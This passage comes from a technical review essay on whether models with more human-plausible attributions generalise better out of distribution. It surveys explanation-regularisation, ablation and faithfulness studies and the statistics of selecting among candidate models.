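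BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard classification loss; $P$ contains the model's scores for all possible answers; and $y$ is the correct answer. This term uses no rationales. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the training data gave a test accuracy of 48.9%. All these methods lowered accuracy on VQAv2, a related dataset in which the common answers stay the same, as one would expect if the methods weaken the model's reliance on common answers, which is still useful there.

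*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) defends such methods by arguing that their training data are poor. In the GQA dataset, matching objects to the human annotation by position marks an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while matching by content marks 2.6, so more than half of the objects marked by position are irrelevant. Many questions also can't be grounded correctly because the model's input lacks the necessary visual information.

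Better rationales might well help more than these did. In the *VISFIS* experiments, where some of the rationales came from exact outlines, random rationales lowered OOD accuracy and human ones raised it. But poor rationale data can't explain why inverted rationales produced the whole gain on VQA-CPv2. So an improvement after training on rationales doesn't by itself show that the rationales caused it.

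### Larger gains on text

In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) report much larger gains than Ferreira and colleagues did. They tried 18 versions of joint ER, combining three attribution techniques with six ways of measuring disagreement. None significantly improved ID performance, but 14 had a higher average accuracy on Movies than ordinary training. Guiding input-times-gradient with the mean absolute difference raised accuracy on Movies from 89.8% to 95.5%, and guiding attention the same way raised it to 96.2%.

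They also trained models on one natural language inference dataset and tested them on MNLI. Of the 18 versions, 15 did better than ordinary training, and the best raised F1 from 46.2 to 55.3. Some versions did badly elsewhere, including one that used a separately trained module to produce the attributions and scored 74.7% on Movies.

The sentiment results come from only three seeds per version. The ordinary classifiers' accuracy on Movies had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so their average has a standard error of about four. Ferreira and colleagues used the same pretrained model, training data and measure of disagreement, but 15 seeds. They found a Movies gain of 0.1 points instead of 5.7 for input-times-gradient, and 2.1 instead of 6.3 for attention. The MNLI gain is better evidence that ER can help, because it is larger relative to the variation between seeds. Ferreira and colleagues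 did not test MNLI.

Joshi and colleagues also varied how many of the training examples had rationales. When they chose these examples at random, accuracy on Movies was 92.4% with rationales for 5% of the examples, 86.2% for 15%, 89.8% for 50% and 95.5% for all of them. These erratic results suggest that chance strongly affected the individual figures.

The rationales did not need to explain individual labels. When the researchers replaced them with lists of sentiment words and marked every occurrence of those words, accuracy on Movies was 95.8%. A list can't show why a particular review is positive, but it contains general knowledge about sentiment words that is probably useful across datasets. The lists did worse on artificial sentences designed to test specific skills, where only one version beat ordinary training.

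### A loss that leaves out attributions

*Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* describes a way to train on rationales without guiding any attribution technique. The classifier sees the rationale on its own, and the loss is low if the correct label gets a higher score from the rationale than from random selections of words from the same text:

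$$-\ln\frac{e^{g(r)}}{e^{g(r)} + \sum_j e^{g(s_j)}}$$

Here $g$ is the score for the correct label, $r$ is the rationale and each $s_j$ is a random selection. If "superb acting" scores 2 and two random selections score 1 and 0, the fraction is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. A classifier can't reduce this loss by changing only what one attribution technique measures.

The researchers combined this loss with the ordinary one, weighting the two differently to produce 30 DistilBERT classifiers for hate speech. They trained only the final layer and measured plausibility with LIME. As plausibility rose, ID accuracy fell, while performance on HatEval, the collection of posts used as OOD data, mostly improved. HatEval performance fell instead when the ordinary loss had very little weight.

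This is the best evidence for the second claim, because plausibility and OOD performance did move together across a pool of classifiers. But the classifiers differed only in the weight on the two losses, and that weight affected both measures, so a developer could have put them in much the same order by the weight alone. The result doesn't establish that plausibility could rank models trained with the same weight but different seeds, or that the trend would appear on a second OOD dataset.

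### Recent results on images

Training on human judgements has also improved some image models. Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2024), in *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency*, added a loss that compares a network's heat map with the regions people marked or looked at. They trained each network ten times to detect computer-generated faces, attempts to fool iris scanners, or abnormalities in chest X-rays.

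The guided networks generalised better on all three tasks. Ordinary training needed 2.4 times as much data to match them on the irises and 6.1 times as much on the X-rays. On the faces, adding more generated images did not close the gap. This is good evidence for training on rationales, especially when data are scarce. The heat maps also agreed better with people, but this is weak evidence about what the networks relied on, because the loss rewarded that agreement and the maps come from the last convolutional layer alone.

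Hong and colleagues reported OOD gains without human rationales. They trained a second network to find the regions the classifier needs, then trained the classifier to make its heat maps match those regions. They trained on each of four photograph collections in turn and tested on the other three. Training with this guidance beat ordinary training in 8 of the 12 combinations. The differences ranged from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 6.6, with an average gain of 1.3.

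On in-distribution data, they also tried guiding the heat maps towards the brightest pixels, which have no particular connection with the object. For one collection, accuracy was 86.90% with this guidance, 86.91% with the learned regions and 85.61% without guidance. For the other three, brightness did worse than no guidance, so meaningless guidance is not generally as good as the learned regions. Guidance from a general-purpose segmentation model, which outlines objects, lowered accuracy slightly for all four.

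Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, fine-tuned a vision transformer on records of where people looked in photographs, changing only its attention weights. A control model was trained on the same records matched to the wrong photographs. The model trained on the correct records agreed with human gaze better than either the control or the original model did, and its accuracy did not change.

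The fine-tuned model's accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of object photographs that differ from the training data, was about the same as before. The results were 89 times more probable if fine-tuning had no effect on accuracy than if it had one. People viewing images freely aren't giving reasons for a label, so comparing the model with their gaze is only a rough test of plausibility. Training guided the model's attention rollout, which was also used for the comparison with human gaze, so the model may still rely on much the same evidence as before.

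Knights then applied an equivalent procedure to ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.3% to 68.7%, and even its correlation with human gaze fell, from 0.39 to 0.11. The effect of guidance evidently depends on the kind of model as well as the human data.

### Choosing among models trained on rationales

If a developer adds ER models to a candidate pool and ranks it by plausibility, a score based on the guided technique mostly measures how well each model learned the explanation loss. A score based on DecompX would favour the two constrained global groups of sentiment classifiers, which did worst on new data.

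Training did make the question-answering models' explanations more plausible. Shrestha and colleagues checked whether the region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three that people considered most relevant. Models trained on human rationales did better on this measure than those trained on irrelevant or random ones, though only 30% of the correct answers passed for HINT and 20% for SCR. Selecting by plausibility would have favored the models trained on human rationales, but their OOD accuracy was the same as the others'.

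A developer can still use ER to produce more candidates, and judge them by something other than plausibility. For the sentiment classifiers, average validation F1 would have been a better guide than plausibility for choosing the training method, though not a safe one. Joint attention guidance had the highest average, 93.6, and did best on Movies and Yelp. Constrained attention guidance came second at 93.4, ahead of ordinary training at 93.0, but did worse than ordinary training on Movies, IMDB and Amazon.

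## Where the inference from highlighted features to robust features breaks

A developer who prefers the model with more plausible explanations infers that the model uses the words or regions an attribution highlights, and that the evidence people mark will still work in a new setting. Either inference can fail while the other holds. Guiding top-layer attention during training can produce highlights that no longer show what the model uses, but highlights can also be a poor guide in models that nobody has trained to look plausible.

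### Two models that read heart scans

Ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Doctors estimate it from ultrasound video, and neural networks can learn to do the same. In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, Han and Kim (2026) compared two networks trained on the same scans, the video transformer VideoMAE and the convolutional network R(2+1)D. As the human rationale, they used an expert's tracing of the ventricle in two frames of each clip.

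The researchers computed heat maps on a 7-by-7 grid, kept the cells with the highest attribution, and calculated what fraction of them lay inside the traced ventricle. They then divided this overlap by the overlap expected by chance. Han and Kim argue that even an uninformative map has some structure, which comes from the network's architecture, so they object to the usual assumption that the chance level equals the share of the image that the marked region covers. They generated random maps, scored them in the same way as the real ones, and used their average score as the chance level. It was 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles fill less of the grid. An overlap of 0.50 is therefore about three times chance for an adult and four times chance for a child.

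On adult scans, VideoMAE's overlap with the ventricle was 3.55 times chance, and R(2+1)D's was 18% higher, at 4.20 times. Both networks seem to focus on the ventricle.

To find out how much each network used the ventricle, the researchers removed it. Painting it black would have added a dark shape that a network might react to, so they filled its cells with pixels drawn at random from the rest of the ultrasound image. This destroys the anatomy but keeps the brightness roughly the same. They also replaced an equal number of control cells elsewhere and compared the two effects:

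$$u = |\text{EF}_{\text{abl}} - \text{EF}_0| - |\text{EF}_{\text{ctl}} - \text{EF}_0|$$

Here $\text{EF}_0$ is the original prediction, $\text{EF}_{\text{abl}}$ is the prediction without the ventricle, and $\text{EF}_{\text{ctl}}$ is the prediction without the control cells. If a network predicts 60% for a scan, 48% without the ventricle and 58% without the control cells, then $u$ is 12 − 2 = 10 points, and removing the ventricle changes the prediction six times as much as removing the control cells. If the prediction without the ventricle were 56%, $u$ would be 4 − 2 = 2 points, and removing the ventricle would change the prediction only twice as much.

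Han and Kim measured an average ratio of six for R(2+1)D and two for VideoMAE, so networks with similar overlap differed by a factor of three in how much they depended on the ventricle. The measurements were consistent when repeated with new random pixels and control regions, with a reliability of 0.90 to 0.98.

The problem is clearer in individual scans. On 62% of scans, VideoMAE's prediction barely changed when either the ventricle or the highlighted cells outside it were replaced, compared with 13% for R(2+1)D. Yet on those 62% of scans, VideoMAE's heat maps overlapped the ventricle at 3.39 times chance, almost the same as its overall average. When higher overlap was used to identify the scans on which a network depended more on the ventricle, the AUC was 0.52 for VideoMAE, which is about chance, and 0.67 for R(2+1)D.

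Real features that the expert left out of the tracing would explain few of the cases. Predictions depended on the cells the heat maps highlighted outside the ventricle, but not on the ventricle itself, in only 3.3% of VideoMAE's scans and 4.8% of R(2+1)D's.

Overlap ranked the two networks correctly. R(2+1)D had the higher overlap, depended more on the ventricle, and had the lower validation error (4.69 against 6.82). But a random guess would rank two models correctly half the time, and the study's other comparisons are less encouraging. R(2+1)D had a higher overlap on children's scans than on adults' (4.71 against 4.20 times chance), although it depended less on the ventricle in children's scans (3.4 against 6.0 times the control). Three VideoMAE networks that differed only in their seeds had overlaps of 0.465, 0.520 and 0.505, and the one with the lowest overlap also had the lowest validation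 error, by a negligible margin. These three overlaps average about 3.0 times the adult chance level, not the published 3.55, so the size of VideoMAE's deficit in overlap is uncertain.

Ablation has weaknesses too. When the researchers replaced the ventricle only in the two frames with a tracing, VideoMAE's predictions moved slightly less than when they replaced the control region. From this test alone, a developer would have concluded that the network ignores the ventricle, when it was using the other 30 frames. Ablation could also miss a network that relies on the ventricle's position or brightness, or on the surrounding muscle.

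### Faithfulness scores on new data

A developer might respond by trusting only attributions that pass an ablation test. These tests need no labels, so the developer can run them on data from the new setting. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, examined how the scores change in new settings. They fine-tuned BERT on six collections of reviews and tested each model on its own collection and two others, using five attribution techniques and a random ranking of the words.

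They measured sufficiency and comprehensiveness, as the *VISFIS* study did, but rescaled both so that higher is better. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the model's original answer given the full text, $p(R)$ the probability given only the highlighted words, $p(x_{\setminus R})$ the probability without those words, and $p(\varnothing)$ the probability given an empty text. In the usual case, where removing words lowers the probability, the scores are

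$$\text{Suff} = \frac{p(R) - p(\varnothing)}{p(x) - p(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Comp} = \frac{p(x) - p(x_{\setminus R})}{p(x) - p(\varnothing)}$$

If the four probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, in the order above, sufficiency is 0.75 and comprehensiveness is 0.5.

The attributions' faithfulness scores often rose on unfamiliar reviews, although the researchers had expected them to fall. For a model trained on Yelp, the sufficiency of scaled attention (attention weights multiplied by their gradients) was 0.32 on Yelp and 0.45 on film-review sentences. The sufficiency of randomly chosen words rose even more, from 0.23 to 0.41, so scaled attention's lead over random choice fell from 0.09 to 0.04. In another pairing of training and test data, the random ranking had higher comprehensiveness than both plain attention and DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activity with a reference value.

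Scaled attention beat the random ranking in every pairing, so some attributions remain informative on new data. But a developer has to compare each score with a random baseline for the same model and data. Otherwise, one model may look more faithful than another only because its confidence responds differently to removing words.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also trained new classifiers on only the words that each technique ranked highest. The words chosen by scaled attention were enough for transfer from film-review sentences to Yelp, where the new classifier had an F1 of 88.1, compared with 87.9 for a classifier trained on the full sentences. They were far from enough for transfer from Yelp to film-review sentences, where the new classifier's F1 was 59.3, compared with 86.8. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not reliably predict how well these classifiers performed, as only four of the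 correlations were statistically significant.

### Flaws that nobody is looking for

In the experiments where explanations exposed a bad model, the model usually relied on something easy to recognise, such as the word "Posting" or a coloured square. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. They worked with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag or a striped pattern, or by blurring the background. To confirm that the resulting model used this signal, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes. They counted a model as spurious if more than 85% of its answers switched to the affected class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

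They compared heat maps using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for two random ones. For plain gradients on hand X-rays, the results with the hospital tag were:

| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.56 |
| Spurious and normal models on untagged images | 0.37 |

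A developer who suspects that a model relies on the tag, and who has tagged images, can see the tag in the spurious model's heat maps. But the tag also appears in the heat maps of a normal model that ignores it, so a plausibility score could penalise the normal model too. Every technique and task had this problem to some extent. Background blur was harder to detect than the tag, even for someone who knew about the blur.

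The untagged images matter most for unknown flaws, because a developer may have no examples that contain the signal. The researchers conclude that the maps wouldn't alert anyone in this case. Their similarity figure of 0.37 only weakly supports this. It is low by their own rule of thumb, so the two models' maps did differ, and the figure doesn't measure whether a person would recognise the difference as a flaw.

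Their study of 200 people addresses that more directly. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Some saw SmoothGrad heat maps, some saw the training images that had most influenced an answer, and some saw scores from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept such as stripes. A control group saw only the model's answers. The median ratings were:

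| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warned about possible signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV scores clearly rejected the spurious model, so heat maps did poorly at helping people decide whether to deploy a single model. They did slightly better at helping people choose between two models. People with SmoothGrad maps and no warning gave the normal model a median rating of 4 and the spurious one a 3, while the control group gave both a 4. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show how often an individual would have chosen correctly.

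Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain much more information about spurious signals than people can see. They trained 100 models on images of simple shapes with a planted signal and 100 without it. They used 70 models of each kind to train a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of model had produced it, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 50% is no better than guessing.

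Accuracy with Integrated Gradients heat maps was 72% to 83% on one set of shapes and 99% to 100% on the other. On the second set, it was at least 98% even for images from an unaffected class that did not contain the signal. People see nothing suspicious in those maps. Cardozo and colleagues also showed that the earlier similarity measures gave nearly the same values for perfect artificial heat maps as for pure noise, whereas their own score fell from 82% for the perfect maps to 51% for the noise.

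These results contradict the claim that explanations contain no trace of an unknown flaw, but they don't support choosing models by plausibility. The classifier was trained on 140 models whose training data were known to contain or lack one particular signal. A developer who could assemble such a collection would already know about the flaw. The pattern the classifier uses may also lie in parts of the heat map that don't affect a plausibility score.

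### What the impossibility theorems rule out

For some popular attribution techniques, there is a mathematical limit on what anyone can infer from the scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied techniques with two properties. One is completeness, which means that the scores for an input $x$ add up to the difference between the model's output for $x$ and its average output over a set of baseline inputs $\mu$:

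$$\sum_j \Phi(f, \mu, x)_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X)$$

The other property is linearity. If a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score must equal the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

Suppose two models each have one feature, the input is $x = 1$, and the only baseline is 0. Model A's output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. Model B's output rises from 0 to 2 over the same range, then falls steadily and passes through 1 at $x = 1$. Both models have $f(1) - f(0) = 1$, so any complete technique gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But a small increase in the feature does nothing in model A and lowers the output in model B. The score depends on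 the distant baseline as well as on the model's behaviour near the input.

The main theorem extends this to many features. Suppose someone uses an attribution to decide between two hypotheses about how the model responds to small changes in a feature, such as "not at all" and "noticeably". Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting a response when there is one, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of reporting none when there is none. For any complete and linear technique and any decision rule based on its scores,

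$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Random guessing reaches this limit. Someone who ignores the model and answers "noticeably" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes ones that behave in either of the two ways near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last requirement.

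These assumptions limit what the theorem implies about plausibility scores. It covers small changes to a feature, not its complete removal, and a word is either present or absent rather than continuously variable. It also doesn't apply to attention weights or plain gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients always succeed at a version of the task with sufficiently small changes. Most importantly, the guarantee has to hold for every possible model, and models trained on real data might be easier to interpret than the worst case.

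To check this, the researchers trained ten networks with different seeds on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data such as credit applications, but no technique did noticeably better than guessing on images. However, the image test concerned small changes to single pixels, and developers usually want to know about whole regions.

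They propose testing the model directly by changing the feature many times and watching the output. For ten features and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, without false alarms, more than 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in a feature moves the output by more than 1%. Han and Kim did a similar but less demanding experiment when they replaced the ventricle.

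Features that carry nearly the same information cause a different problem. Suppose "superb" and "acting" almost always occur together in the training reviews. One model may learn to rely on "superb" and another on "acting", with equal accuracy. An attribution faithful to each model must rank the words differently for each, so it can't also be stable across equally good models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) has a computer-checked proof that no ranking of all the features can be both. It suggests averaging attributions over many models, which restores stability but removes the differences a developer needs to choose between them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups of features instead. If annotators mark only "superb", the model that relies on "acting" gets a lower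 plausibility score even though it is equally accurate.

### Whether a model can use what people mark

Even if an attribution is perfectly faithful, the words that people mark may not be good evidence for a model. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested this on six datasets in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* by giving models only those words.

In one example, the model had to check the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The source text named the album in one sentence and gave the release date in the next, which called the album only "it". The human rationale left out the album's title. Given only the marked words, the model lost nearly all its confidence in its original answer. People can leave out words the model needs because they have already read the full text. Some labels also have no words to mark. For example, when annotators highlight personal attacks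 in comments, they usually mark nothing for the label "no attack".

The researchers compared four types of model. RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, was the most accurate, yet on five of the six datasets the human rationales were less sufficient for it than for the much simpler logistic regression or random forests. Choosing the model for which the human rationales are most sufficient could therefore mean choosing a less accurate one. When RoBERTa saw only the marked words, its accuracy improved on some datasets and fell on others, including SST, the source of the film-review sentences that Ferreira and colleagues used for training. The rationales for SST came from an algorithm applied to people's ratings of phrases, so rationales collected differently might give a better result.

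A later paper, *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021), looked more closely at MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions. A BERT model answered 68% correctly from the full text and 74% from the human rationales alone, so on average the rationales helped by removing distractions. But of the 26% it got wrong from the rationales alone, it answered 27% correctly from the full text. Overall, the rationales corrected the answers to about 13% of the questions and spoiled the answers to about 7%.

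Both kinds of test have biases. An ordinary model may do badly on rationales alone only because such fragments are unfamiliar. Training a model on rationales avoids this, but the model may then learn to predict the label from how people marked the text. On e-SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, such training raised accuracy on rationales alone to nearly 100%, probably because annotators had different instructions for each label.

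The MultiRC experiments also suggest that plausibility metrics penalise irrelevant words too much and missing words too little. The rationales lost their advantage over the full text when the researchers dropped about 40% of the words in each one, but adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less damage. A model that relies on all the marked words plus some others may therefore do better than one that relies on only half of them, yet average precision can be higher for the second. For a four-word rationale, a ranking that begins with two irrelevant words and then lists all four marked ones has an average precision of 0.52. A ranking that begins with two marked words and puts the other two in 19th and 20th place scores 0.59.

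### Noise on marked and unmarked text

The best evidence that human rationales identify robust features comes from Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. They replaced words in training reviews with random ones, either in the text that people had marked or in the rest, and trained classifiers on the results. If the marked words are more robust, replacing them should hurt performance on new data more than replacing the other words, which might even help.

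For half of the experiments, the marked text consisted of the words that editors had changed to reverse a review's sentiment. For the other half, annotators had highlighted their reasons. With all the marked or all the unmarked words replaced, accuracy changed by the following numbers of points:

| Classifier and type of marking | Marked words replaced: film reviews (ID) | Marked words replaced: Yelp (OOD) | Unmarked words replaced: film reviews (ID) | Unmarked words replaced: Yelp (OOD) |
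|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, edited words | −11 | −28.7 | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT, edited words | −18.4 | −31.4 | −16.1 | −13.6 |
| SVM, highlighted words | −11 | −16.9 | −17.3 | −14.6 |
| Longformer, highlighted words | −14 | −26.4 | −17.3 | +3.9 |

An SVM (support vector machine) is a simple classifier, and Longformer is a transformer for long texts. In all four cases, damaging the marked words lowered accuracy more on Yelp than on film reviews, and damaging the unmarked words lowered it less on Yelp. The damage to the marked words did more harm on Yelp even though it affected fewer words, since the unmarked text in a review is much longer. When Kaushik and colleagues repeated the experiment with words chosen by attention or gradients instead of by people, the pattern did not appear. So people seem to know something about which words will transfer that attention and gradients don't capture.

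The researchers explain the pattern with a small linear model. A label $y$ depends on a causal feature $x_1$, while a second feature $x_2$ is only correlated with it because both have a common cause. If the regression sees $x_1$ exactly, it gives $x_2$ no weight. If it sees $x_1$ with added noise, it starts to rely on $x_2$. When all the coefficients and the other variances in their model are 1, and the noise has variance $s$, the weights are

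$$\beta_1 = \frac{3}{3 + 2s}, \qquad \beta_2 = \frac{s}{3 + 2s}$$

With no noise, the weights are 1 and 0. At $s = 1$ they are 0.6 and 0.2, and at $s = 3$ they are equal. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that a network's imperfect representation of the text acts like this noise. A classifier that represents "superb acting" poorly would then give more weight to cues such as the film's genre. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, a sentiment classifier treated "horror" as one of the most negative words and "romance" as one of the most positive.

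This supports the link between marked evidence and robust evidence, but only on average, and it doesn't follow that a model should ignore everything else. BERT lost 13.6 points on Yelp when the researchers replaced the unmarked words in its training reviews, so it had learned something from those words that also helped on the new data. Similarly, under strict explanation regularisation, the sentiment classifiers that relied most on marked words were the least accurate on every OOD dataset. Kaushik and colleagues add that even a spurious link between genre and sentiment, learned from book reviews, may hold for audiobooks, though it may fail for kitchen appliances.

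### A marked word that changes its meaning

Marked words can also fail to transfer, as "predictable" would between film and car reviews. Suppose a developer trains two sentiment classifiers on reviews of budget flights and will use one of them on furniture reviews. Model A answers "positive" whenever a review contains "cheap". Model B answers "positive" whenever it contains "thanks". In this invented example, each setting has 50 positive and 50 negative reviews, and the words occur in the following numbers of them:

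| | Flights: positive | Flights: negative | Furniture: positive | Furniture: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cheap" | 45 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| "thanks" | 43 | 7 | 40 | 10 |

On flights, model A gets 45 positive and 45 negative reviews right, so its validation accuracy is 90%, compared with 86% for model B. Annotators mark "cheap" as a reason for liking a flight but never mark "thanks", so model A's explanations are also far more plausible. They are completely faithful too, because deleting "cheap" always changes the model's answer from "positive" to "negative".

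On furniture, where "cheap" usually means badly made, model A gets 5 positive and 20 negative reviews right, an accuracy of 25%. Model B's accuracy is 80%. Anyone choosing by validation accuracy, plausibility or any mixture of the two would have picked model A.

Collecting new rationales might not reveal the mistake. For the review "The table looks cheap", annotators would mark "cheap" as the reason for the label "negative". Model A also highlights "cheap" but predicts "positive". An unsigned plausibility score, which ignores which label a word supports, is therefore perfect even though the prediction is wrong.

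Better classifiers can distinguish "cheap tickets" from "looks cheap", but their attributions may still highlight "cheap" in both, just as model A's do.

Reversals like this are probably not typical of the shift from film reviews to Yelp. Replacing the marked words with noise lowered accuracy on Yelp by 17 to 31 points, whereas it would have raised accuracy if most of those words had changed their meaning. A developer facing a different shift could ask someone who knows the new setting what each of the marked words that a model relies on most would mean there.

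## Why a correlated signal may still choose the wrong model

Even if plausibility were correlated with OOD accuracy, but too weakly for the experiments to detect, a developer who chose models by plausibility might gain very little, or even end up with a worse model than if they had used validation accuracy.

### How much a correlation is worth

Suppose that a signal and OOD accuracy are both normally distributed across the candidates, with correlation $r$, and that OOD accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. A candidate whose signal is $z$ standard deviations above average then has an expected OOD accuracy $r z \sigma$ above average. In a pool of $K$ candidates, the highest signal lies on average $m_K$ standard deviations above the mean, where $m_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. Choosing the candidate with the highest signal, instead of one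 at random, therefore gains on average

$$G = r\,\sigma\,m_K$$

For 15 candidates, $m_K$ is about 1.74. If $\sigma$ is one percentage point, the formula and the same assumptions give:

| Correlation with OOD accuracy | Average gain from choosing among 15 | Chance that the higher-scoring of two models is more accurate | Chance that the model chosen from 15 is below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.17 points | 53% | 43% |
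| 0.33 | 0.57 points | 61% | 28% |
| 0.86 | 1.49 points | 83% | 1% |

The last two correlations are close to those that Ying and colleagues measured for sufficiency and ID accuracy in their main pool. With two finalists, choosing by a signal whose correlation is 0.10 is hardly better than tossing a coin.

Plant breeders use much the same formula. In *In pursuit of a better world*, progress depends on how strictly breeders select, how accurately they can judge a plant's genes, and how much those genes vary. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) derives a similar rule for ranking embryos by a genetic score for height. It stresses that the gain rises in proportion to the correlation but only very slowly with the number of candidates. For a developer choosing among models, doubling the pool from 15 to 30 raises $m_K$ from 1.74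 to 2.04, so training twice as many models yields 18% more gain. The paper also examines large families with adult children. In most of them, the child with the highest score was not the tallest, even though such scores explain about a quarter of the variation in height, a correlation of about 0.5.

A weak signal helps more when the candidates differ more. The ordinary sentiment classifiers that Ferreira and colleagues trained had a standard deviation of 4.4 points on full-length film reviews, so choosing among them using even a signal with a correlation of 0.10 would gain about 0.8 points.

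The formula assumes that the relationship stays linear up to the highest signal. That is a strong assumption, because a correlation describes the whole pool, while the developer deploys only the model with the highest score. If that model is faulty, the developer still deploys it, even if the signal ranks the other 14 well.

### What a second signal adds to validation accuracy

A developer nearly always has validation accuracy already, so the useful question is what another signal adds to it. Let $r_V$ and $r_S$ be the correlations of validation accuracy and the signal with OOD accuracy, and let $c$ be their correlation with each other. With everything measured in standard deviations, the best linear prediction of OOD accuracy gives the signal a weight of

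$$w_S = \frac{r_S - r_V\,c}{1 - c^2}$$

The weight is zero when $r_S = r_V c$. For example, if $r_V = 0.86$ and $c = 0.38$, a signal whose correlation with OOD accuracy is 0.33 adds nothing to the prediction from validation accuracy. The signal predicts OOD accuracy only because it is correlated with validation accuracy, as plausibility might be if longer training improves both.

If the same signal were uncorrelated with validation accuracy, the best combination of the two would correlate at 0.92 with OOD accuracy, and the gain from choosing among 15 candidates would rise from 1.49 points to 1.60. If $c$ were 0.60, the signal's weight would be negative. Among models with equal validation accuracy, those with a higher signal would then tend to have lower OOD accuracy. A developer who used the signal to break ties would therefore tend to pick the worse model, even though the signal correlates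 positively with OOD accuracy across the pool.

University admissions researchers face the same problem when they ask whether an entrance test adds anything to school grades. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, recommend the semipartial correlation, which is the correlation between the outcome and the part of the test score that grades don't predict. Ying and colleagues made a comparable check by adding plausibility and the other explanation metrics to ID accuracy, and found no improvement.

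A signal that does add information can still do harm if it gets too much weight. Suppose the developer standardises both measures and adds them up. The correlation of the sum with OOD accuracy is

$$\frac{r_V + r_S}{\sqrt{2 + 2c}}$$

With $c = 0$, this is 0.84, slightly lower than for validation accuracy alone, even though the signal carries independent information. With $c = 0.38$, it is 0.72, and the gain falls from 1.49 points to 1.24. To find the right weights, the developer would need OOD accuracies for a similar pool of models, and usually doesn't have them.

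### When the candidates are nearly alike

These examples assume a correlation of 0.86 between validation accuracy and OOD accuracy. That figure comes from a pool of models trained in many different ways, and it would be much lower in a pool of models that perform about equally well.

Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, describe the effect in admissions. A university can compare entrance scores with later success only for the students it admitted, all of whom had high scores, so the correlation it observes is lower than the one among all applicants. Psychologists call this range restriction. Rearranging a standard correction formula by Thorndike gives the correlation $r'$ that remains when the spread of the predictor shrinks to a fraction $k$ of what it was:

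$$r' = \frac{r\,k}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2k^2}}$$

For $r = 0.86$ and $k = 0.2$, $r'$ is 0.32. The slope of the line and the scatter around it stay the same, but the candidates now cover only a fifth of the line's length, so scatter accounts for most of the differences between them. This may partly explain why ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy well for the question-answering models but not for sentiment classifiers that differed only in seed.

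Zimmermann and colleagues quote the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an examination by how well it ranks the people who passed it. For someone choosing between seeds, however, the lower correlation is the relevant one, and relying on the 0.86 from a more varied pool would be a mistake.

Range restriction also changes how much a second signal can add. Suppose OOD accuracy had a standard deviation of one point in the varied pool. In the restricted pool, perfect selection among 15 candidates would gain 0.93 points, while validation accuracy would gain only 0.30. The signal with $r_S = 0.33$ and $c = 0$ would gain 0.57 points, nearly twice as much as validation accuracy, and the signal with $c = 0.38$ would gain almost nothing. A pool of near-equal models is therefore the best place to test an independent signal. Among the sentiment classifiers, plausibility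 showed no clear correlation with OOD performance, but their plausibility scores varied little from seed to seed, which would have lowered any correlation.

Thorndike's formula requires a straight-line relationship with equal scatter along its whole length. It can't predict a reversal, such as the one Teney and colleagues found when they compared versions of a single network on tissue images.

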